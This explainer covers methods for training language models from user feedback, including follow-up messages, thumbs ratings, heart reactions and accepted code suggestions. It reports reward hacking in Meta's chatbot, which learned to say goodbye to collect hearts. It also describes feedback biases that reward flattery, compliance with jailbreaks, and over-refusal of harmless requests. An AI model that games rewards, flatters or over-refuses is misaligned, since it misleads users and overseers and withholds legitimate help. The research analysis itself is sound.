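The simulated users always edited towards a fixed set of preferences, which real support staff don't. A team with edited drafts could start with the combined loss, after removing edits that add facts or actions missing from the context. Drafts that staff sent unchanged can't form pairs, but they are worth keeping as examples to imitate, provided the staff read them before sending.

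## User follow-up messages as evidence of preference

Customers can answer the assistant's replies, though they can't edit them. In trace t-4821 the customer wrote back, "That's wrong. It's 30 days for a refund, and after that you only give store credit." A message like this can show that a response was bad, what was wrong with it and how to write a better one. It can also contain facts or wishes that the assistant had no way of knowing, which can make a preference pair unreliable.

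### What the next message can mean

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* sorts follow-ups into six classes. The examples below are invented replies to the 60-day answer.

| Class | Example | Evidence about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | "That can't be right." | Probably bad, but the user doesn't say why |
| Correction | "That's wrong. It's 30 days for a refund." | Probably bad, and the user names the fault |
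| Rephrasing | "I'm asking about an unopened kettle, after 40 days." | It may have missed the question |
| Request for clarification | "Is that 60 days from delivery or from the order?" | It may have left something out |
| Praise | "Great, I'll send it back today!" | The user is pleased |
| No feedback, such as a new request | "Do you sell descaler?" | Little or none |

Praise is poor evidence that the 60-day answer was correct, because a customer who doesn't know the policy has every reason to like it. Complaints are uncertain evidence too. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which adapts models to individual users, assumes only that the answer after feedback is better on average. A follow-up may continue the task instead of asking for a revised answer, and users change their goals.

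Teams usually use a language model to sort these messages. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, GPT-4o-mini labelled every follow-up in about 110 conversations. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it marked did contain feedback. Low recall is tolerable as long as nobody treats the unmarked answers as good, because a missed complaint then only makes the dataset smaller. A false positive is worse because it turns an acceptable answer into a rejected one.

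### How often users complain or praise

Published rates of user feedback range from a few percent to over 90%, even though these four studies all use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from users who got free access in exchange for sharing their chats. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, used GPT-4o to classify user messages. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used an open model to classify 10,000 follow-ups. *WildFeedback* used GPT-4o to look for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand.

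| Study | What it counts | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | All user messages, including first requests | 26.5% | 1.25% |
| Peng and colleagues | Follow-ups | 17% | 1% |
| *WildFeedback* | Utterances in conversations of several turns | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| *WildFeedback* | Conversations with at least one such utterance | 9.1% | 3.7% |
| *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* | Follow-ups | 92%, both kinds together | |

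The reported rates differ partly because the studies count different units. Jin and colleagues include first requests, which can't be feedback. Without them, their figures rise to 36% negative and 1.7% positive. *WildFeedback* counts 628,467 utterances but doesn't specify whether they include the model's messages. If they do, there are about 166,000 follow-ups and 17% of them express dissatisfaction, the same share that Peng and colleagues found. Otherwise, the share is about 6%.

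Differences in how the studies define negative feedback explain much of the remaining difference between their results. Jin and colleagues count any new attempt at the same request that adds a detail or a clarification as negative. Peng and colleagues told their classifier to require strong evidence and label everything else "neutral". The hand-labelled study counts rephrasing and requests for clarification as negative feedback. Its small sample is also weighted towards long conversations. Nearly half of the follow-ups came from the fifth turn or later, and 85 of those 86 contained feedback. Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a larger sample, where 83% of user messages after the fifth turn were new attempts with feedback.

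Follow-ups are a much better source of rejected responses than of chosen ones, because users rarely praise a response. Praise makes up between 1% and 5% of follow-ups across the counts, and the 5% figure is right only if *WildFeedback*'s utterances include the model's messages. *WildFeedback* also defines satisfaction broadly. When people labelled its satisfied messages, 18% of the labels were "getting there", meaning that the user saw an improvement but still wanted more. Silence can't be counted as praise either, since users who leave may have their answer or may have given up.

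### From complaint to pair in WildFeedback

*WildFeedback* turns complaints into pairs in four steps:

1. **Detection.** GPT-4o reads 148,715 conversations and labels each user message with any of nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out a factual error.
2. **Summary.** GPT-4o finds the user's original request and writes out the preferences that the feedback reveals, such as "The user prefers concise answers."
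3. **Rewriting.** GPT-4o answers the same conversation again, with the preferences and an instruction to be safe in its system prompt. Its answer becomes the chosen response, and the disliked one the rejected response.
4. **Filtering.** OpenAI's moderation service removes some harmful conversations.

One set-up produces 20,281 pairs. In the other, the model being trained writes both responses but is given the preferences only when it writes the chosen one. GPT-4o then compares the two responses, using the preferences as a checklist, and the researchers discard pairs where it doesn't rate the chosen response higher. This leaves between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs, depending on the model.

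The researchers skipped this last check for the 20,281 pairs with GPT-4o's answers because the chosen response won more than 70% of the time in a sample of 500. In up to 30% of the pairs, the chosen response may therefore fit the user's wishes no better than the rejected one.

The dissatisfaction labels are also uncertain. GPT-4o's agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, close to the 0.70 and 0.54 between two people. GPT-4o found only 48% of the dissatisfied messages, but it was right about 83% of those it marked. When it compared responses using the checklist, it agreed with people 57% of the time, while people agreed with each other 63% of the time.

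The researchers fine-tuned three models on the chosen responses and then trained the models with DPO. For comparison, they did the same with new responses to UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4o ranked those responses without user feedback. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before training | WildFeedback, GPT-4o's answers | UltraFeedback, GPT-4o's answers | WildFeedback, own answers | UltraFeedback, own answers |
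|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 34.9% | 32.5% | 29.0% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 30.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 39.4% | 40.6% | 42.6% | 38.3% |

Most of the improvement also appears with UltraFeedback, which doesn't use user feedback. WildFeedback beats it by 1.3 to 4.3 points in five comparisons and trails it by 1.2 points in the sixth. Some of this advantage may also come from WildFeedback's prompts, which come from real conversations rather than the instruction datasets UltraFeedback uses.

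GPT-4o compared two versions of Llama 3 on 540 held-out WildFeedback requests. The version trained on WildFeedback won 45.5% of the comparisons and lost 38.8% to the one trained on UltraFeedback. The WildFeedback version's win rate rose to 50.8% when GPT-4o also saw the preferences the user expressed later.

### Information that arrives after the answer

Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one for carbonara and replies, "It has to be vegan." The carbonara was a reasonable answer to the original request. If a preference pair has only that request as its prompt, with a vegan recipe as the chosen response and the carbonara as the rejected one, training on it teaches the model to guess that people who ask for pasta are vegan.

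Preference pairs built from complaints overstate how many users share the complaint, because satisfied users often say nothing. Suppose 100 people ask for a pasta recipe and get carbonara. If 8 are vegan and object, while the other 92 cook it and say nothing, the dataset gets eight pairs that rank a vegan recipe above the carbonara and none that rank them the other way. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these pairs puts the preference for the vegan recipe at 100%, though a vote among all 100 people might have put it near 8%.

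The kettle customer's correction doesn't have this problem. The 30-day limit was in the retrieved policy, so the assistant should have given it to anyone who asked. If the customer had written, "That's wrong. I'm a gold member, so I get 90 days," the assistant couldn't have known about the membership. A classifier would label both messages as corrections, so sorting by class wouldn't separate them.

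*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* shows how much rewritten answers can depend on what the user says later. For Chatbot Arena requests where the user disliked the original answer, GPT-4o-mini wrote one new answer from the request alone and another using the user's follow-up. A reward model then compared the two new answers, once with the follow-up in its prompt and once without it.

| Comparison | Win rate with the follow-up visible | Win rate with it hidden |
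|---|---|---|
| New answer from the request alone, against the original | 81% | 86% |
| New answer using the follow-up, against the original | 89% | 61% |
| New answer using the follow-up, against the new one from the request alone | 48% | 19% |

If the follow-up is hidden, the reward model has the same information the assistant had when it answered. Judged on that information, the answer that used the follow-up usually looks worse than one written without it.

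The researchers then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 new answers of each kind. They tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-turn questions, and on 500 of WildBench's longer requests. These are the scores for models trained on WildChat requests:

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
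| Random requests, request alone | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests with a disliked answer, request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests with a disliked answer, using the follow-up | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three training sets, the one using the follow-ups gave the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below its starting score. With requests from Chatbot Arena, the WildBench result was the same, but only Vicuna benefited on MT-Bench.

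One explanation the researchers offer is that a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes may follow WildBench's clear, detailed requests less closely. It is also possible that the follow-ups help only with easier questions. The models trained by imitating the new answers, not on preference pairs, so the experiment doesn't measure what DPO would do with the same material.

### Keeping later wishes out of the pair

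A team can keep only the feedback that would be valid for anyone asking the same question. A judge tests each pair by comparing both responses in the original context, without the follow-up. A correct answer about the kettle would pass, because the policy is in the context. The vegan recipe should fail, or at best tie with the carbonara.

This test will also remove some good corrections, because judges often can't detect the problems users point out, as *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports. The test will remove fewer of these corrections if the judge can look up facts.

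Some of the requirements that users state in follow-up messages were predictable. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) sort follow-ups to a shopping agent into five types, one of which covers requirements the agent could have inferred from the shopper's profile, the conversation or common sense. If the profile already says that a shopper is vegan, recommending pancetta is a mistake, and the follow-up that points it out is valid training data. The prompt in the preference pair must then include the profile.

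The instructions for writing the new answer matter too. One revision prompt in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* allows only information that was available when the user asked and forbids any mention of the earlier answer. Without the second rule, a chosen response could open with an apology for a mistake that doesn't appear in the pair's prompt.

The assistant's next logged reply often has this flaw, so using it as the chosen response is risky even when it fixes the problem the user complained about, and it may not fix the problem. In the Chatbot Arena data, the reward model scored the reply after the complaint higher than the original reply 58% of the time with the follow-up visible and 25% of the time with it hidden.

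**Adding the missing requirement to the prompt** makes the pairs that fail the test usable. With "Give me a vegan pasta recipe" as the prompt, the vegan recipe is clearly better than the carbonara, and the pair trains the model to follow a stated requirement. However, such pairs are often easy and may teach a capable model little, because it can already recognize that carbonara isn't vegan.

Jin and colleagues use a version of this remedy. A language model summarises each user's past conversations as a "persona", which might include a liking for answers with statistics. The model being trained uses the follow-ups to rewrite those of its answers that users disliked. It is then trained on the rewrites using DPO, with the persona added to the prompt. The researchers compared this with training on rewrites made without the follow-up or the earlier answer.

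| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's original answers, persona in the prompt | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the follow-up | 47.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites using the follow-up, with personas | 54.9% | 35.2% |

OpenAI's o3 judged the answers in the middle column by how well they suited each user and followed the request. The follow-ups and personas added 7.6 points in that column but almost nothing on AlpacaEval 2, which has no user history. This fits the view that much of the information in follow-ups is about particular users.

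The result also depended heavily on filtering. The researchers used reward models to discard pairs of low overall quality and rewrites that scored below the original. Training improved the user-based win rate by 23.4 points with these filters and by 2.5 points without them, so much of the useful signal may have come from the reward models. The complaints were also less accurate than they would be in real conversations, because the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, which might not have the faults that users complained about.

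For mathematics, Jin and colleagues simulated users without personas, because whether a step is correct doesn't depend on the user. These simulated users pointed out a faulty step in each of 10,000 incorrect solutions without correcting it. Training on the revised solutions raised a Llama model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

**Teaching the model to ask** is a third option, in which the chosen response is a question such as "Do you have any dietary requirements?" This makes sense when the right answer varies a lot between users and a wrong guess has serious consequences. In the pasta example, asking would make all 100 users send an extra message to save 8 of them from sending one, so a recipe with a suggested vegan substitute is probably better. In the refund example, if the customer hadn't mentioned that the kettle was unopened, asking would be better than promising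 money or credit on a guess. The training file needs examples where asking is the better response and examples where answering directly is, or the assistant may learn to ask about everything.

### Praise for the wrong answers

Positive follow-ups avoid the problem of users adding new wishes later, but they can reward harmful answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. Many of those from Chatbot Arena were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. The users praised the model for complying, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Negative feedback can also teach a model to comply with harmful requests, since some users complain when it correctly refuses them.

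Peng and colleagues encountered such complaints when they trained a reward model, WildReward, on 186,000 single responses. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the user's satisfaction in each follow-up on a five-level scale: rejection, correction, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. The researchers dropped the neutral responses and numbered the other levels from 1 to 4.

Each response has a label of its own, so the method doesn't need a second response. It uses ordinal regression, which treats the levels as ordered without assuming that they are equally far apart. For a response $y$ to context $x$, the model estimates the probability that the label $\ell$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is

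$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(\ell>k)\log P(\ell>k\mid x,y) + \mathbb{1}(\ell\le k)\log\big(1-P(\ell>k\mid x,y)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities. For example, if the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. If the user had in fact corrected the answer, the label is 2 and the loss is $-\log 0.9 - \log 0.4 - \log 0.9 = 1.13$.

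Some users complained about justified refusals, so gpt-oss-120b checked whether each refused request was harmful. This corrected only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, but had a large effect on the 4-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the right response on a standard test.

| Training data | Harmful request, refusal is right | Harmless request, answer is right |
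|---|---|---|
| With the 572 corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the corrections, the reward model scored an answer above almost any refusal, but after they were added it wrongly scored refusals higher for 28% of harmless requests. The corrections therefore improved safety but reduced helpfulness. Similarly, customers will complain when a support assistant correctly declines to refund a kettle after 40 days, and training on those complaints could produce an assistant that approves refunds it should decline.

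It is also unclear how many of WildReward's labels reflect what users thought. When a follow-up was unclear, the labelling prompt allowed gpt-oss-120b to mark the response positive or negative using its own judgement. The researchers also relabelled about 12,310 neutral responses as positive because a similar message nearby was positive. By their figures, positive labels make up roughly 29% of the dataset, but in their first sample of follow-ups, negative messages outnumbered positive ones 17 to 1.

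WildReward still works well as a reward model. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style can distort a reward model's scores. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On the older RewardBench, WildReward scored 86.0%, below most of the conventional models, the best of which scored 95.1%.

Peng and colleagues then used it to label pairs for DPO on a Llama model. The average score on six tests rose from 58.1% to 62.6% with new responses at every training step, but only to 58.6% with pairs prepared in advance. The comparison slightly favours the first method, which chose from eight responses per prompt instead of four.

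### Learning from follow-ups without pairs

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train directly on follow-ups, without a judge, a reward model or a second response. Their method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed version of itself. The same model evaluates its answer twice, once with the original context and once with the user's follow-up added as a hint. For the $i$-th token of the answer, the training signal is

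$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives this token with the original context, and $q_i$ is the probability with the follow-up added. Both take the answer's earlier tokens into account. Training makes a token more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. On average, this has the same effect as moving the model's predictions towards those it makes with the hint.

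For the 60-day answer and the customer's correction, the numbers might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the follow-up | Probability with it | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.08 |
| "Unopened" | 0.40 | 0.44 | +0.10 |
| "60" | 0.70 | 0.02 | −3.56 |

Training lowers the probability of the mistaken words and barely changes the rest. DPO, by contrast, gives every token in a response the same weight, so the model has to learn which tokens matter from the differences between many pairs.

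The researchers trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which yielded about 50,000 follow-ups. They also trained the larger Qwen model on a random WildChat sample of the same size. ChatGPT wrote the logged answers, so the training was off-policy and only approximated the intended method.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | Qwen3-8B, random WildChat |
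|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding (Arena-Hard) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Most of the gains are small, and two Olmo models improved by only about a point on AlpacaEval 2. But the method did more than copy the logged answers, since ordinary fine-tuning on them cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9. Follow-ups with useful feedback worked better than random ones, which did little damage. In the researchers' examples, an unrelated message such as "What is 27*4?" after a drafted email left $A_i$ close to zero throughout.

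Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the method. If users choose their follow-ups in a certain rational way and the model makes statistically optimal use of the hint, the average signal for a whole answer equals the user's reward minus a normalising term. Unlike the $Z(x)$ in DPO, this term depends on the answer as well as the context, so even under these assumptions the answer with the strongest signal isn't necessarily the one the user likes best.

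If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds "It has to be vegan," self-distillation still produces a strong signal against words such as "bacon," because the follow-up is relevant even though the original request never mentioned a diet. This is an advantage in a model that serves one person, but in a shared model it spreads one user's wishes to everyone. In a test of personalization with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 follow-ups. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes after 250 follow-ups, the model adapted again.

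It doesn't distinguish honest feedback from manipulation either. A user who objects to every refusal will push the model towards complying, and the researchers warn that people could exploit this over time. They suggest adding principles to the hint for the model to consider when it interprets the feedback.

Zhang and colleagues sort follow-ups before using them to train a shopping agent by self-distillation. A language model classifies each follow-up and explains what it reveals, and the researchers discard changes of topic. The teacher version of the agent receives the follow-up and the explanation, while the version being trained receives only what it would have in use. A support team could sort more strictly by also discarding follow-ups that contain facts or wishes missing from the original context. It would keep the kettle customer's correction, because the policy confirms it, but discard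 the gold member's.

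## Thumbs, reactions and accepted suggestions

The kettle customer explained what was wrong with the answer, but many customers only press a button. Thumbs, emoji reactions and accepted code suggestions each label a single response, so they give no comparison with another. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports that only 0.5% to 5% of production interactions receive feedback. Raters also aren't a random sample of users, because people mostly rate when an answer delights them or, more often, when something goes wrong.

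### How honest ratings can reverse a ranking

Suppose the shop tries two styles of reply, one blunt and one flattering. The blunt replies satisfy more customers, but the flattering ones get more thumbs-up because customers who are satisfied with a blunt reply rarely rate it.

| | 1,000 blunt replies | 1,000 flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | 800 | 600 |
| Share of them who rate | 1% | 5% |
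| Thumbs-up | 8 | 30 |
| Dissatisfied customers | 200 | 400 |
| Share of them who rate | 10% | 3% |
| Thumbs-down | 20 | 12 |
| Positive share of all ratings | 29% | 71% |

The better style looks far worse, even though every customer rated honestly. Collecting more ratings wouldn't correct this, because it would narrow the margins of error but leave the shares at 29% and 71%.

Recommender systems have the same problem, because people choose which items to rate. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, treated it as a problem of causal inference. The standard correction, inverse propensity scoring, divides each rating's contribution by the chance that the user would give one:

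$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{o_i}{p_i}\,\ell_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses, $o_i$ is 1 if the user rated response $i$ and 0 if not, $p_i$ is the chance of a rating, and $\ell_i$ is the training loss on that response. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) shows that the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss over all responses, rated or not, because the average value of $o_i$ is $p_i$ and the two cancel.

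In the example, each thumbs-up for a blunt reply gets a weight of 100 and each thumbs-down a weight of 10. That gives 800 satisfied customers and 200 dissatisfied ones, which matches the true satisfaction rate of 80%. The same method gives 60% for flattering replies. The large weights make the estimate noisy, since one extra thumbs-up for a blunt reply counts as 100 more satisfied customers.

### When the chance of a rating is unknown

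This correction works because the table lists separate rating rates for satisfied and dissatisfied customers. A real log gives only the overall rates, which are 28 in 1,000 for blunt replies and 42 in 1,000 for flattering ones. Weighting by those rates stops flattering replies from counting for more just because they are rated more often, but it gives every rating within a style the same weight, so the positive shares stay at 29% and 71%.

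Thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts aren't enough to determine the share of good answers. Morandi and Viswanathan point out that each topic in a log has three unknowns (the share of good answers and the rates at which users rate good and bad ones) but only two observed counts. For example, 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down from 1,000 answers are consistent with 80% of answers being good, if users rate 1% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. They are equally consistent with 40% being good, if those rating rates are 2% and about 3.3%.

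They tested several corrections on 10,232 responses from UltraFeedback, counting a response as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. About 62% of the responses were good by this measure. They then simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating on a bad answer as on a good one.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 26% |
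| Weighting by each topic's overall rating rate | 38% |
| Model with one pair of rating rates for all topics | 85% |
| Model with assumptions about typical rating rates | 55% |

The last method assumes that users rate about 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one, with wide uncertainty around both figures. Its 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%, and in 50 simulations the interval always contained the true value. However, the test favoured this method because the simulated rating rates for good answers ranged evenly from 2% to 12%, averaging exactly the 7% that the method assumed.

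Such assumptions can fail when the style of an answer affects which customers rate it. If the shop assumes that dissatisfied customers are 2.5 times as likely as satisfied ones to rate either kind of reply, it estimates satisfaction at 50% for blunt replies and 86% for flattering ones. Both estimates are higher than the raw shares, but their order is still wrong because satisfied customers are more likely than dissatisfied ones to rate flattering replies.

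It is more reliable to grade a random sample of replies, whether or not customers rated them. With 200 graded replies in each style, the margins of error are about 6 and 7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 80% from 60%. Morandi and Viswanathan also recommend a small labelled set for checking whether a correction has worked.

### A classifier as the reward

A team can train on single ratings without building pairs. The simplest way is to train a classifier that predicts whether a response will get a thumbs-up, then use its prediction as the reward in reinforcement learning. WildReward, the reward model trained on follow-up messages, uses a version of this approach with four levels instead of two.

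Signals such as hearts and copied answers add a difficulty, because they have no negative form. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have read it and moved on. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act. If $q$ is the chance that the user likes the answer and $t$ is the chance that they act, then the chance that they liked an answer they didn't copy is

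$$P(\text{liked}\mid\text{not copied}) = \frac{q(1-t)}{1-qt}$$

Suppose $q$ is 80%. If users copy 90% of the answers they like, there is only a 29% chance that they liked an uncopied answer. If they copy just 5%, the chance is 79%, so not copying an answer is almost no evidence that they disliked it.

Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to estimate $q$ and another to estimate $t$, and uses both estimates to set how much each uncopied answer counts as negative. In a simulation on UltraFeedback, its predictions explained 52% of the variation in the true preferences, compared with 48% for the best of the other corrections and 15% for a classifier that treated every uncopied answer as negative.

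ImplicitRM has an identification problem similar to that of the thumbs data. If users copy an answer 4% of the time, it could be that 80% like it and 5% of those copy it, or that 40% like it and 10% of those copy it. The guarantee that the method is unbiased assumes that it has estimated these probabilities correctly. Wang and colleagues varied how often users act on answers they like, but only between 10% and 90%, and real reaction rates can be far lower.

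### Kahneman–Tversky optimization

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) trains the policy directly on responses labelled desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss for one response is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\Delta(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

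Here $\Delta(y)$ is the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the reference model, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the desirable and undesirable examples. If training makes a desirable response more likely only by changing the model's output in general, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely improves.

Measuring $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy throughout training. KTO instead matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero.

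Trace t-4821 can go into a KTO dataset as it is, with the 60-day answer marked undesirable. At the start of training, the log-ratio $\Delta(y)$ and $z_0$ are both 0, so with $\lambda_U = 1$ the loss is 0.5. If $\Delta(y)$ falls to −6 while $z_0$ rises to 2, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is $1-\sigma(0.8) = 0.31$. However, this example doesn't include a correct answer. Making the 60-day answer less likely could make "You have 45 days" more likely, so the dataset also needs correct refund answers marked desirable.

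The weights can correct an imbalance between the two labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the desirable examples have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. If there are ten times as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up, $\lambda_D$ would be between 10 and 15, with $\lambda_U$ set to 1. They also suggest giving undesirable examples more total weight when avoiding bad answers matters most, as it does for refund promises.

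These weights don't correct for who chose to rate. In the blunt-and-flattering example, flattering replies make up 30 of the 38 thumbs-up (79%) but 12 of the 32 thumbs-down (38%), so KTO would train the assistant to flatter. If every customer had rated, flattering replies would make up 43% of the positive labels and 67% of the negative ones, and KTO would train the assistant away from flattery. A separate weight for each example could fix this, but the team would first need to know how likely each rating was to be given.

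KTO also treats each label as a judgment of the response, so a thumbs-down on an honest handover makes handovers less likely even if no better reply was possible. A same-prompt pair would avoid this by comparing the handover with the alternatives.

The experiments show that KTO does not need paired responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the OpenAssistant dataset using only one response per prompt. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's good answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on the full pairs. The difference is within the margin of error, but KTO used 72% less data. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still outperformed the DPO version after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples and increased the weight of the rest.

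The labels in these experiments came from preference datasets, with the preferred response marked desirable and the other undesirable. The results therefore don't show how well KTO works when users choose what to rate. KTO has some protection against random labelling errors, because a response whose log-ratio is very far from $z_0$ has almost no effect on training. For the same reason, it can ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

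### Love reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) tested a classifier-based reward on Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. Users can hold a finger on a message and select a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

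They built a dataset of a million messages and resampled it so that 10% had a heart. The rest counted as negative, including any that users liked without reacting to them. Resampling gives the classifier more positive examples, but it multiplies the odds of a heart by 111. A prediction of 10% therefore corresponds to a real chance of 0.1%, and a prediction of 50% to about 0.9%, though the order of the predictions stays the same.

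The classifier was good at predicting which model versions would get more heart reactions. The researchers ran ten versions on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the classifier's average predictions with the changes in heart reactions in live A/B tests, where different users get different versions. The correlation was 0.95. But none of the ten versions had been trained directly on heart reactions, so the test couldn't show whether the classifier would stay accurate for a model trained to raise its score.

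Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used reward weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
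| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Even the 28% gain amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 95% interval for the 9.7% gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and it is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts from the same user as independent. The 28% gain is much more certain.

The farewells are an example of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The classifier had partly learned when people react, and the policy learned to create those moments. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version said goodbye after each message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

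The classifier also gave low scores to justified refusals, as WildReward did before its labels were corrected. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counter the effect. To prevent unnecessary farewells, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on training chat models to be engaging on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes similar side effects, including too many emoji and a preachy tone, and reports that later rounds of training corrected them.

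### Accepted suggestions at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion that appears, so missing labels are a much smaller problem than with thumbs. The editor's developers can also include the option of suggesting nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

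$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training with a more complex version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two changes gives about 1% more accepted suggestions, so most of the benefit came from showing users fewer suggestions they would have rejected.

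Cursor later used live feedback to train Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model, runs its standard tests and releases the new version. The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, reported without margins of error, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response time fell by 10.3%.

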